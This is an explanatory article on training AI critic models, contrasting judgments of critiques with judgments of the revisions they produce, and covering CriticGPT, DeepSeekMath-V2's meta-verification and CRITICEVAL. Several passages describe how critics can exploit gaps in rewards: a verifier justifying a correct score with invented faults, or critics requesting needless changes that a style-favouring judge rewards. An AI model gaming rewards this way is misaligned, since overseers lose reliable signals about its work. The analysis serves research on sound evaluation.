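# Judging critiques or judging the answers they produce: why the two preferences can disagree as training signals

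## The two comparisons, with a worked example

Critique-guided revision uses written comments to improve a language model's output. A model, called the actor, carries out a task, such as answering a question or summarising a story. Its first response is the initial answer. A critic model reads the task and the initial answer, then writes a critique that assesses the answer, points out its faults and may suggest how to fix them. The actor reads the critique and writes a revised answer, a step many papers call refinement. The critic and actor can be separate models or one model working under two sets of instructions.

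In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on every step of this loop. In one example from their data, the task is to summarise the setting of a short story about a quiet king. The initial answer places the story in a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The revised answer places the kingdom in Minecraft and keeps the rest of the summary almost word for word.

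A judge, who may be a person or another model, decides whether critique has helped, and can do so before or after the answer is revised. Given two critiques of the same initial answer, the judge can read both and pick the better one before any revision exists. This choice is called a critique preference. Alternatively, the actor can revise the initial answer twice, once in response to each critique, and the judge can pick the better revision without reading the critiques. This choice is called a revision preference, a term that also covers comparing a revised answer with the initial one.

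The two verdicts often agree, since a critique that finds the real faults ought to help remove them. When they disagree, it matters which one a developer has collected, because either can serve as training data, and each would train the critic away from the critique the other favors.

### Two uses for a critique

Critiques can help a person judge an answer. When Saunders and colleagues asked human labellers to find flaws in summaries, those given model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than those working alone. In a small feasibility study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) had four human supervisors rate a paper on the basis of an AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original ratings at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have settled some points that had divided the original reviewers, or the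 supervisors may all have anchored on the one text they shared, a danger the 2026 paper raises. Four ratings are too few to tell which explanation is right.

In both cases, the answer under review stays the same, so there can be no revision preference. The critique's value depends on whether its reader ends up with a more accurate opinion.

The other use of a critique is repair. The actor reads the critique and revises the answer, and what matters is the revised answer. A person deciding whether to trust a summary benefits from a complete list of its faults, including those that nobody could fix without going back to the source. The actor benefits only from the items it can act on. Uptake, meaning how fully the revision makes the changes suggested in the critique, applies only to repair, because a person who only has to reach a verdict doesn't revise anything.

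### From preferences to training signals

The standard way to train a language model on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps. First, developers train a model to follow users' requests. They then collect pairs of outputs with the better one labeled, and use the pairs to train a reward model, which assigns a score to any output. Finally, they have the language model write many outputs, score each with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. This last step is the reinforcement learning, because the model learns from scores instead of copying examples.

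Getting from pairs to numbers takes an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output y a score r(y) and fixes the chance that one output beats another by the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 0.41 gives 60%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the labels in the data most probable.

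Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and, as *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) explains, optimises the language model on the preference data themselves. The method keeps a frozen copy of the model as it stood before training. For each pair it works out how much more probable the model in training makes the preferred output than the frozen copy does, works out the same ratio for the rejected output, and pushes the first up relative to the second. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, write the loss for a single pair as

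−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ] )

where y⁺ is the preferred output, y⁻ the rejected one, π the model in training and π_ref the frozen copy. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that sets the scale. Only the direction of the preference enters this loss. A narrow win and a rout count the same.

Suppose a critic model in training writes two critiques, A and B, of the same answer. A judge prefers the text of A, but the revised answers that follow B are better. DPO raises the probability of A relative to B if the developer labels the pair by the judge's preference, and lowers it if the developer labels the pair by the quality of the revised answers. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a score for the critique's writing is higher for A, while an outcome reward, which depends only on the revised answer, is higher for B.

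Revision preferences can also train the actor. Kim and colleagues take revised answers that a judge prefers to the initial ones and run DPO on the actor, with each revised answer as the preferred output and its initial answer as the rejected one. The actor then learns to write on its first attempt what it could previously write only with help.

### Judging the text and judging the result

Let Q(c) be a judge's assessment of a critique c as a text, given the task and the initial answer but no revision. A critique preference for A over B means that Q(A) > Q(B).

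The judge's instructions determine what goes into Q. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes training critics on the value of the revisions that followed, and it includes prompts for both kinds of judgment. To compare answers, the judge model receives the task and the two answers. To compare critiques, it receives the task, the initial answer and the two critiques, and weighs the critiques' accuracy, clarity, constructiveness, objectivity, thoroughness and tone. It must also pay particular attention to their suggestions for improvement. A critique preference can therefore take revision into account, but the judge has to predict which critique would help without seeing either one used.

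The value of a critique's revisions, U(c), comes from watching. The actor reads c and writes a revised answer y, and the judge compares y with the initial answer y₀:

U(c) = the average of v(y, y₀) over the revised answers y that the actor writes after reading c

Here v is 1 if the judge prefers the revised answer, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the initial answer. The critique utility U is the average of v, or the probability that a revised answer beats the initial one, with ties counting half. U is an average because a language model samples its words and may write a different revision each time. Yu and colleagues have the actor write five revised answers per critique. Their judge model compares each one with the initial answer twice, with the order swapped, because judge models tend to favour one position. The mean of the ten verdicts is the estimate of U.

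U depends on the actor and the judge as well as the critique, so the full notation would be U(c; actor, judge). Kim and colleagues gave identical critiques to smaller and larger actors, and the larger actors improved the answers more. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that when only one of two revised answers had repaired the fault, judge models often failed to prefer it and leaned towards changes of style, so a cosmetic edit can win. A claim that one critique is more useful than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the actor and the judge.

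Q depends on a judge too, so whether it predicts U depends partly on which judge supplies it. *FeedEval* (2026) sorted feedback on essays into high and low quality twice, once with its own evaluator and once with GPT-5.1, a much larger general-purpose model. Two small language models then revised the essays using the feedback, and a third model, trained to score essays, measured the gain. Feedback that the paper's own evaluator rated high brought consistently larger gains than feedback it rated low. GPT-5.1's ratings showed no such consistent pattern.

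An actor can also revise its answer without a critique, which Saunders and colleagues call direct refinement, and this often works. In Yu and colleagues' tests on five actors, answers revised this way scored 72.6 out of 100 against the initial answers, where 50 means no change overall. A critique with a utility of 0.70 may therefore be worse than no critique, even though it sounds helpful. This baseline doesn't affect the comparison between two critiques given to the same actor for the same answer, because it is the same for both, but it matters when deciding whether to run the critic at all.

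### An invented example

Suppose a user asks why the Earth has seasons, and the initial answer is that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer. This example and its numbers are invented.

Critique A is thorough but does not give the right cause. It rejects the distance explanation, points out that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons at the same time, and notes that the answer leaves out the length of the day and that its last paragraph repeats the first. Critique B is a single sentence that says to replace the distance explanation with the tilt of the Earth's axis, which leans each hemisphere towards the sun for half the year.

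A judge who compares the two critiques prefers A 60% of the time. This is reasonable, because everything in A is true and A covers four faults while B covers one.

Suppose a weak actor with unreliable knowledge of astronomy revises its answer using each critique separately. Critique A points out that the explanation is wrong but doesn't supply the right one, so the results vary. Sometimes the actor correctly names the tilt as the cause. Sometimes it trims the repetition and leaves the explanation unchanged, which the judge calls a tie, and sometimes it makes up a worse cause. With B, it usually copies in the correct sentence. A stronger actor can already explain the role of the tilt, so it only needs a critique that points out the error.

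| Actor | Critique | Revision better | Unchanged | Worse | Critique utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Weak | B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Strong | A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Strong | B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.90 |

For the weak actor, the definition gives A a utility of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 and B a utility of 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.80.

The judge could also compare the revisions with each other. If it compares one of the weak actor's revisions after A with an independently drawn one after B, and treats revisions in the same column of the table as equally good, B's revision wins 48% of the time, A's wins 15%, and 37% are ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives B a win rate of 66.5%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model trained on the critique preferences would score A above B by 0.41, while one trained on these revision preferences would score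 B above A by 0.69.

With the stronger actor, the critique preference and the revision preference agree. This actor can use all of A. It adds the tilt, covers the hemispheres and the length of the day, and cuts the repetition. B leads it to change one sentence, and the judge occasionally finds the result no better than the original. A now leads by 0.95 to 0.90, although both critiques are the same as before. A developer who measured utility with the weak actor and then deployed the critic with the strong one would have trained the critic on the wrong label.

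Changing the judge can have the same effect. A judge who likes tidy prose and cannot tell one wrong cause from another would count the weak actor's trimmed revisions after A as improvements and those with a made-up cause as ties. A's utility would then be 0.7 plus half of 0.3, or 0.85. If B's revisions score as before, A now leads with the weak actor too, although 60% of that actor's revisions after A still give a wrong explanation of the seasons.

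### Beating the initial answer and beating another revision

For the weak actor and the first judge, critique utility and the head-to-head comparison of revisions both favour B. The two measures can disagree, though, even when the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose critique C always leads to a small gain, while critique D leads to a large gain 60% of the time and to no change otherwise. Every revision after C beats the initial answer, so C has a utility of 1.0. D's utility is only 0.6 plus half of 0.4, or 0.8, because ties count as half. But in a head-to-head comparison, D's revision beats C's 60% of the time, because a large gain beats a small one.

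Critique utility measures how often a revision improves on the initial answer, but not by how much. If the small gain is worth one point and the large gain three, C adds one point on average and D adds 1.8. C is better for a user who needs every answer to improve a little, and D for one who cares about average quality. "Gave better revisions" can therefore mean two different things, and experiments in this field have measured both.

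The trouble comes from comparing everything with one fixed text. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied the same practice in language model rankings in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. Evaluators often compare every model with a single reference model, the anchor, to reduce the number of comparisons. The researchers tried 22 anchors on 750 prompts and found that the strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors, because nearly every model loses to the strongest and beats the weakest. With the strongest model in the set, OpenAI's o3, as the anchor, the verdicts separated two competing models in only 45% of cases, compared with 61% for the best anchor.

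Critique utility uses the initial answer as the anchor. If that answer is very poor, almost any revision beats it, so good and mediocre critiques both get utilities near 1. The anchor study's advice applies well here. Evaluators should use a natural baseline where one exists, and then avoid conclusions about pairs they never compared. The initial answer is the natural baseline for judging whether a critique helped, but it gives only an indirect comparison of which of two critiques helped more.

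Inconsistent judges add to the problem. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows that judge models can prefer one output to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, so a ranking against a fixed baseline depends on which baseline is chosen. The paper proposes comparing every output with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. For critiques, this takes many more comparisons. With four critiques and five revised answers per critique, comparing every revision with the initial answer takes 20 comparisons, while comparing every pair of revisions that follow different critiques takes 150.

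### The cost of small samples

Even with the right actor and judge, U(c) is an average that must be estimated from a few draws. In the seasons example with the weak actor, B's true average is 0.25 higher than A's. Single verdicts have a variance of 0.1725 after A and 0.11 after B, so with five revisions per critique, the measured gap has a standard deviation of about 0.24, nearly as large as the gap itself. Under a normal approximation, A's measured average would be higher than B's about 15% of the time. An exact count gives a similar result, with A strictly ahead in about 10% of samples and tied with B in another 9%.

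The critiques are harder to rank with the stronger actor, because the true gap between them is only 0.05. With five revisions per critique, the worse critique ranks higher about a third of the time. To bring the error rate below one in twenty, a developer would need 13 revisions per critique with the weak actor and 68 with the strong one. Judging each revision twice, in both orders, guards against position bias but adds no new revisions from the actor. Yu and colleagues concede that five revisions may be too few.

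How much sampling errors matter depends on the use. In training, they fall on both sides, so over thousands of pairs they add noise to the signal without reversing it. A critique preference requires only one comparison and has no such noise, since no actor is involved, but it can be systematically wrong. If a judge reliably prefers critiques like A where the actor needs critiques like B, a larger dataset only reinforces the wrong preference in the critic. A judge who compares answers can also make systematic errors, as the fondness for tidy prose showed, and sampling more revisions will not average those out.

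### When the initial answer is already right

Suppose instead that the initial answer on the seasons had needed no fixing, because it named the tilt of the axis and explained it well. A critique that correctly finds no fault gives the actor no reason to change anything, so the revised answer is the same as the initial one. The judge calls a tie, and the critique earns a utility of 0.5, the most an honest critique can earn in this case.

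A needless critique of a correct answer can score above 0.5, the utility of leaving the answer unchanged. Suppose the critique requests a friendlier opening and a closing summary. The judge prefers the revision 50% of the time, sees no difference 40% of the time, and in the remaining 10% notices that the actor garbled the explanation while rewriting it. The utility is 0.5 plus half of 0.4, or 0.70. A critic trained on this signal learns to request stylistic changes to correct answers, even though one correct answer in ten becomes wrong. A judge who cared only about correctness would score 90% of these revisions as ties and the rest as losses, for a utility of 0.45, which ranks the needless critique below leaving the answer unchanged.

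Critique preferences are also difficult to rely on here, because they depend on whether the judge knows that the initial answer is right. A judge who knows this will prefer the critique that leaves the answer alone, but one who doesn't may mistake the other critique's list of suggestions for diligence.

Common experimental designs add to the pressure to find fault. For question answering and mathematics, Yu and colleagues instruct the critic to find problems with the answer and the actor to revise it to improve its quality. Neither prompt explicitly allows for an answer that needs no changes. When their judge model compares two answers to a mathematical problem, it receives a reference solution but has to weigh helpfulness along with correctness, so a more pleasant version of a correct answer can still win. Saunders and colleagues also force their model to write a critique even when the answer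 is perfect. They handle the problem with a separate yes-or-no task, in which the model decides whether the answer contains flaws, and its score can determine whether to ask for a critique. This task tests discrimination, the ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one, which neither Q nor U measures directly.

Revising answers without good grounds can lower their scores. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) had a system revise its answers using reports from a "blind" judge, one that lacked the information needed to check them. On a benchmark of factual questions, for example, the judge saw the question and the answer but not the source material. The system ended below its starting score on all three benchmarks, by 0.092 on instruction-following, 0.073 on the factual questions and 0.037 on school mathematics, where the interval just reaches zero. Pressure to revise, without any evidence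 to go on, did more harm in mathematics, lowering the score by 0.193. Blind feedback was also harmful when the judges came from different model families, while the benefit of informed feedback depended on which judge gave it.

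## Ranking critiques directly: OpenAI's CriticGPT

The most detailed early account of training a critic on critique preferences is OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). It describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a programming question and an answer, quotes the lines it identifies as faulty and comments on each. Contractors ranked competing critiques, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train the model to write critiques that would rank highly. Saunders and colleagues (2022) had not used RLHF to train their critics.

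People who compare a model's answers for RLHF miss more of the mistakes as the answers get better. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, presents it as a way to help these people, and mentions plans to build similar critics into the company's labelling process. The critiques were therefore meant for someone about to rate an answer.

### From inserted bugs to a reward model

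Each training example started with a real request to ChatGPT and the Python code it wrote in response. In most cases, a contractor then inserted a subtle bug into the code and described the bug as though they had caught it in code review. In one illustration, the user wants a function that makes a list of n lists. The tampered version repeats a reference to a single list n times, so changing one list changes them all. Contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this requirement strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

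The same contractor then compared four critiques of the tampered code. Three came from models, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. For each critique, the contractor used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate whether it

- pointed out the inserted bug
- missed any clear and severe problem
- contained at least one nitpick
- contained at least one invented problem
- was concise
- was good overall, relative to the other three.

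Contractors tended to overrate their own descriptions but sometimes ranked a model's critique higher. The token counts in the paper's appendix imply about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones.

OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ranking, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that scored higher. In the previous section's notation, OpenAI trained the critic on Q, the judge's assessment of the critique as a text, with no actor or revised answer in the training loop.

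### A serious bug and a false claim, or two quibbles

McAleese and colleagues use an example to show why the overall rating is difficult. Two critiques discuss the same faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other raises two quibbles and contains no errors. The first is arguably more useful despite its false claim.

The separate ratings record these strengths and weaknesses but not how much each should count. OpenAI told contractors to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks. Each contractor then had to decide how to judge a critique that met some of these standards and failed others.

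A later OpenAI team, which included one of CriticGPT's creators, wrote the trade-off down as a formula. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer built into Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. They want each comment to maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

We can apply this to the dilemma with some invented numbers. Suppose that checking a comment loses 1 point, a false alarm loses 2 more, fixing the serious bug gains 10 and fixing a quibble gains 0.5. The comment on the serious bug scores 10 − 1 = 9 and the false claim scores −1 − 2 = −3, so the first critique scores 6. Each of the two quibbles scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the second critique scores −1 even though everything in it is true. The first critique scores higher as long as the extra penalty for a false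 alarm is less than 9.

The harm from a false claim depends on who reads the critique. An experienced programmer may dismiss it in seconds, while an actor model that follows every instruction may break working code. Trębacz and colleagues similarly argue that automated checks used to train a code-writing model should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise some false alarms, while a reviewer that comments on people's code has to keep false alarms rare or people will stop using it. The same pair of critiques can therefore deserve opposite rankings in the two settings.

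### Why longer critiques find more and invent more

Each extra comment in a critique might catch the real bug, but it might also be wrong. Contractors rated whether a critique contained *at least one* invented problem, so longer critiques are at a disadvantage even if their individual comments are just as reliable. If each comment independently had a 15% chance of being false, 28% of critiques with two comments would contain a false claim, as would 56% of those with five. McAleese and colleagues saw a similar pattern across models, where those that invented bugs more often also caught more of the real ones.

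They used a search procedure to control the balance. It forces the critic to open a quotation from the code, which commits it to commenting on something, and samples four continuations. The reward model picks the best two. The procedure then forces each of these to open another quotation, and the cycle runs for four rounds, producing 28 candidate critiques. The winner is the candidate with the highest value of

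reward model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, but a long critique still needs a good score from the reward model to win. The team tried four settings, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages. Coverage and the rate of nitpicks and invented problems both rose with length. The reported results mostly use the setting that averages four passages.

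The same search also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but couldn't get their rate of false claims as low as CriticGPT's. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would help human raters most. Finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of RLHF data at each setting, which was too expensive.

### How the critiques ranked

One test used ChatGPT answers with naturally occurring errors. An earlier rater had scored each answer low and clearly described its fault. Contractors who didn't know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. The 62.8% figure has a 69% confidence interval of 60.5% to 65.1%. A conventional 95% interval would be about twice as wide and still well above 50%.

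The human critics were contractors from the pool used to train ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' experience in Python. They spent around 50 minutes on each critique but made fewer comments than the models, and some didn't know the software library used in the code. The comparison shows how CriticGPT ranks against the people who would otherwise do this work, but it is weak evidence of how it would rank against the best human reviewers.

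CriticGPT did even better on inserted bugs than on naturally occurring errors. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and it caught substantially more of the bugs. The inserted bugs resembled its training data, whereas a person had already spotted the naturally occurring errors, which favours the human critiques. Training on inserted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely inserted.

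Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT alone. Yet raters preferred these joint critiques to unassisted human ones only 60.4% of the time, no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to the unassisted ones. Removing false claims evidently didn't noticeably increase overall preference. OpenAI's announcement says that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform" those without it 60% of the time, meaning that another contractor preferred their critique.

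### Why a known bug makes the ranking more reliable

To rank two critiques of unfamiliar code, a rater has to check every claim and work out what each critique missed, which amounts to reviewing the code from scratch. A rater who can't do this may judge by style, or credit an obscure claim because it sounds expert. A rater who already knows about a serious bug can instead look for it in each critique.

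McAleese and colleagues measured how often two raters preferred the same critique in a pair. Raters often disagreed on poorly rated ChatGPT code with no reference bug, and agreed significantly more often on code with an inserted bug and a description of that bug. The two conditions used different code, so this comparison can't show how much the description alone helped. Raters also agreed more on whether a critique had caught the reference bug than on whether it was comprehensive or whether it nitpicked or invented problems.

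Critics trained only on unmodified code performed far worse in tests that GPT-4 graded. The team suspects that disagreement among raters produced a poor reward model. Unmodified code also contains fewer severe bugs, so the critics may have had less to learn from.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, keeping the critiques fixed and changing only the method of judging them. They hand-labelled a small sample of 49 model-written critiques, each comparing two responses, as correct or incorrect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 36 correctly when it judged them directly, and 45 when the method was to extract each critique's main points and measure their overlap with a human critique of the same responses. The human critiques helped the smaller, weaker GPT-5 mini more, raising its count from 24, about what chance would give,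 to 42.

A reference bug lets raters check whether a critique reported that bug, but not whether the critique's other comments are true. CriticGPT's raters agreed less about those other comments.

### The missing test of revisions

McAleese and colleagues did not have anyone revise code in response to the critiques, so their results contain no revision preferences. They say the ideal evaluation would be to train one code-writing model on labels from raters helped by a critic and another on labels from unaided raters, then compare the two models' code. They judged this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They also warn that critics could introduce their own consistent biases into the labels.

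OpenAI tested whether critiques changed people's judgments of answers, with mixed results. In one experiment, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater read the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. Some of this gap may come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to.

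The other experiment used difficult competition problems, where a test suite determines which solutions work. Contractors saw one passing and one failing solution and had 20 minutes to identify the passing one without running code. Critiques from an early version of the critic, which lacked the length search, did not help significantly. The team had sampled many solutions to find convincing failures, and suspects that a single critique of each solution was not enough to expose them.

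Trębacz and colleagues later collected evidence on whether critiques lead to revisions. They regard CriticGPT as a forerunner that wasn't suitable for deployment. Their own reviewer can read a whole codebase and run code, and programmers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This figure doesn't measure whether the changes improve the code.

### Checking whether the reported faults are real

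CriticGPT's reference bugs test whether a critique finds a known fault. Meta-verification tests whether the faults that a critique reports exist. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, introduced this step while training a critic of mathematical proofs, which they call a verifier. The verifier lists the faults in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, or 0 if it is fatally flawed. At first the reward depended only on the output format and the distance from an expert's score:

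score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier could earn this reward in full by giving a bad proof the correct score of 0, even if it justified the score with a fault that didn't exist.

To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues had mathematical experts rate the quality of the verifier's analyses, then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to reproduce those ratings. An analysis gets 0 if every fault it reports is invented, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all the faults are real, the score it gives follows from them and the wording is accurate. The verifier's new reward is the score reward multiplied by this rating.

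The table applies these rules to an invented proof that has two fatal gaps, two minor slips and an expert score of 0. In this example, the output format is correct and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Faults reported | Verifier's score | Score reward | Meta-verification rating | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fatal gaps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One fatal gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One fatal gap and one invented fault | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
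| One invented fatal fault | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both minor slips | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The score reward is the same for the first four analyses, including the one that reports only an invented fault. An actor that used that analysis to repair the proof would be trying to fix something that was already correct. Meta-verification removes the reward for that analysis.

The meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that finds no faults, even when the proof has obvious errors, and only the score reward penalises such an analysis. A verifier that reports only one of the two fatal gaps therefore gets full marks, although an actor following its advice could leave the other gap open. The rules also don't settle McAleese and colleagues' dilemma in this case, since an analysis that reports a real fatal gap and an invented fault earns 0.5, the same as one that reports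 two accurate quibbles.

After Shao and colleagues added meta-verification to the reward, the average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its proof scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier supplied both these ratings and part of the training reward, so the gain partly reflects how well the verifier learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

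In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked models' critiques against expert analyses, using 888 model-written proofs in which experts had marked the errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts' account. Across the 11 models and settings tested, the average drop was 12.3 percentage points. A model compared each critique with the experts' notes, and its judgments matched those of human assessors 96.7% of the time, which also suggests that a reference makes critiques easier to judge.

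Kong and colleagues also trained one verifier on its verdicts alone and another on both its verdicts and its reasons. The second rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, and the first rejected 67.3%. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the difference comes from a few proofs, but it suggests that rewarding sound reasons can improve the verdicts too.

Correct verdicts can hide bad reasons outside mathematics too. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a human expert and two OpenAI models all preferred the same set of advertisements. The expert's four reasons included a missing product name and a broken length limit. One model, o3, gave three of the four reasons, while the smaller o3-mini gave none and praised the emoji instead.

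Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, try to reward coverage and accuracy together. They train a judge model that writes a critique of two answers and then picks one. A second model, which has learned from a small set of human critiques, lists the key points that a sound critique should cover, and marks each as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e as the respective counts, the critique earns

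2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With four key points, a critique that gets two right and omits two scores 0.67, while one that gets two right and misstates two scores 0.50. Misstating a point therefore lowers the score more than omitting it. But the score covers only the listed points, so inventing a fault about something else doesn't lower it. The judge receives this reward only when it also picks the correct answer. Judges trained this way beat those from competing methods on seven benchmarks of how well a model judges answers.

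DeepSeek's system does use its critiques to repair proofs. In its most intensive search, it pairs each of the 64 best proofs so far with eight analyses, favouring those that report faults, and writes a refined proof from each pair. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, and it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad this way. But the verifier's reward doesn't depend on whether a refined proof is better, and Shao and colleagues don't compare repairs based on the verifier's analyses before and after meta-verification.

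## Cases where better-rated critiques gave better revisions

Two years before CriticGPT, Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to answer, critique and revise, then tested on summaries whether the critiques it rated highly also helped it write better answers. OpenAI never tested whether CriticGPT's critiques led to better code.

### Choosing a critique by its predicted helpfulness

In the helpfulness task, the model reads a question, an answer and a critique, and predicts whether the critique is valid and helpful. The helpfulness score is the probability it gives to "yes" rather than "no". In conditional refinement, the model reads the same three texts and writes a new answer that addresses the critique. In direct refinement, it revises the answer without a critique.

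The helpfulness score is a version of Q, and the rate at which revised answers beat the initial ones is a version of U, so the team could choose critiques by Q and measure the effect on U. For each answer, they sampled several critiques, kept the one with the highest helpfulness score, and had the model use it to revise the answer.

Revisions made with the best of several critiques appeared to be better than revisions made without a critique. An unselected critique gave no clear advantage. Choosing from more critiques seemed to help more, although the results are noisy.

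The actor's ability also mattered. Across five models of increasing capability, the stronger ones improved their answers with both kinds of refinement, while the weaker ones gained little or nothing. In this test, each model estimated whether its initial and revised answers contained flaws, and could keep the initial answer based on that comparison. Without that option, the small models did exceptionally badly at revising with a critique.

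Sampling eight critiques takes more computation than writing one direct revision, so Saunders and colleagues added two baselines with a similar compute budget. In the first, the model wrote eight new answers from scratch and kept the best, which did about as well as using selected critiques. In the second, the model revised the initial answer directly eight times and kept the best revision, which looked stronger than using critiques.

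In that second baseline, the model chooses among finished answers, whereas in the critique method the same model chooses among critiques and the answer is then revised once. Choosing among answers worked at least as well. Because only one of the methods used critiques, the difference between them isn't limited to what the model judged. But the result fits the team's other finding that the models seemed to recognise flaws they couldn't put into a critique. A model can use that knowledge when choosing between answers, even if it can't write it down.

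The setup also favoured agreement between Q and U. The same model scored the critiques and used them, so it may have given higher scores to critiques it could carry out, an advantage a separate judge wouldn't have.

### Ratings and repair rates

*CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared critiques that differed much more in quality. The benchmark covers five language tasks, such as translation and summarising, and four tasks in mathematics and programming. GPT-4 rated critiques from three sources on a scale from 1 to 10. Two models, InternLM2-20B and Llama 2 70B, then revised the same answers using critiques from each source. The revised answers in mathematics and programming were checked against known solutions and test cases, and GPT-4 also rated the revised answers for the language tasks.

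| Source of critiques | Critique rating, maths and code | Correct after InternLM2 revised | Correct after Llama 2 revised | Critique rating, language tasks | Rating of InternLM2's revisions | Rating of Llama 2's revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.24 | 7.15% | 5.33% | 5.63 | 5.71 | 5.54 |
| InternLM2-20B | 7.53 (probably 5.01) | 10.33% | 12.47% | 6.85 | 5.80 | 6.32 |
| Reference critiques | 8.00 | 50.50% | 42.34% | 8.00 | 7.48 | 7.11 |

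The three sources rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them differ greatly. Taken at face value, the figures for InternLM2 as the actor rise by only 3 percentage points as the critique rating goes from 2.24 to 7.53, then by 40 points over the last half point of rating.

The 7.53 is probably a misprint. In the paper's detailed results, InternLM2's critiques in mathematics and programming average 5.01, and 7.53 is GPT-4's average. With 5.01, the two steps in critique rating are about equal, at 2.8 and 3.0 points. The claim about the last half point then no longer holds, but the second step still brings more than ten times the gain of the first.

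The top rating needs care too, because no judge awarded it. Lan and colleagues set the reference critiques at 8 by definition and had GPT-4 rate the others relative to them. They label the references "human-annotated", but GPT-4 drafted them, and annotators reviewed the drafts and revised about a quarter. Critiques that people wrote from scratch averaged 5.61, compared with 7.84 for GPT-4's own. The human critiques contained fewer mistakes but missed more faults and left out more suggestions. The revision test didn't include the human critiques, so it's unclear whether they would have helped an actor more than GPT-4's.

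For mathematics and programming, GPT-4 also had the correct solutions when it drafted the references. Annotators removed direct mentions of those solutions, but a critic who knows the right answer can still point to the exact step that went wrong and explain what belongs there. Much of the 40-point jump may therefore come from the critic knowing the answer. A weak actor benefits from that knowledge, just as the actor in the seasons example benefited from being told about the Earth's tilt.

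Even so, InternLM2 failed on about half of the problems when given the reference critiques, perhaps partly because actor models don't always correct their answers when the feedback is right.

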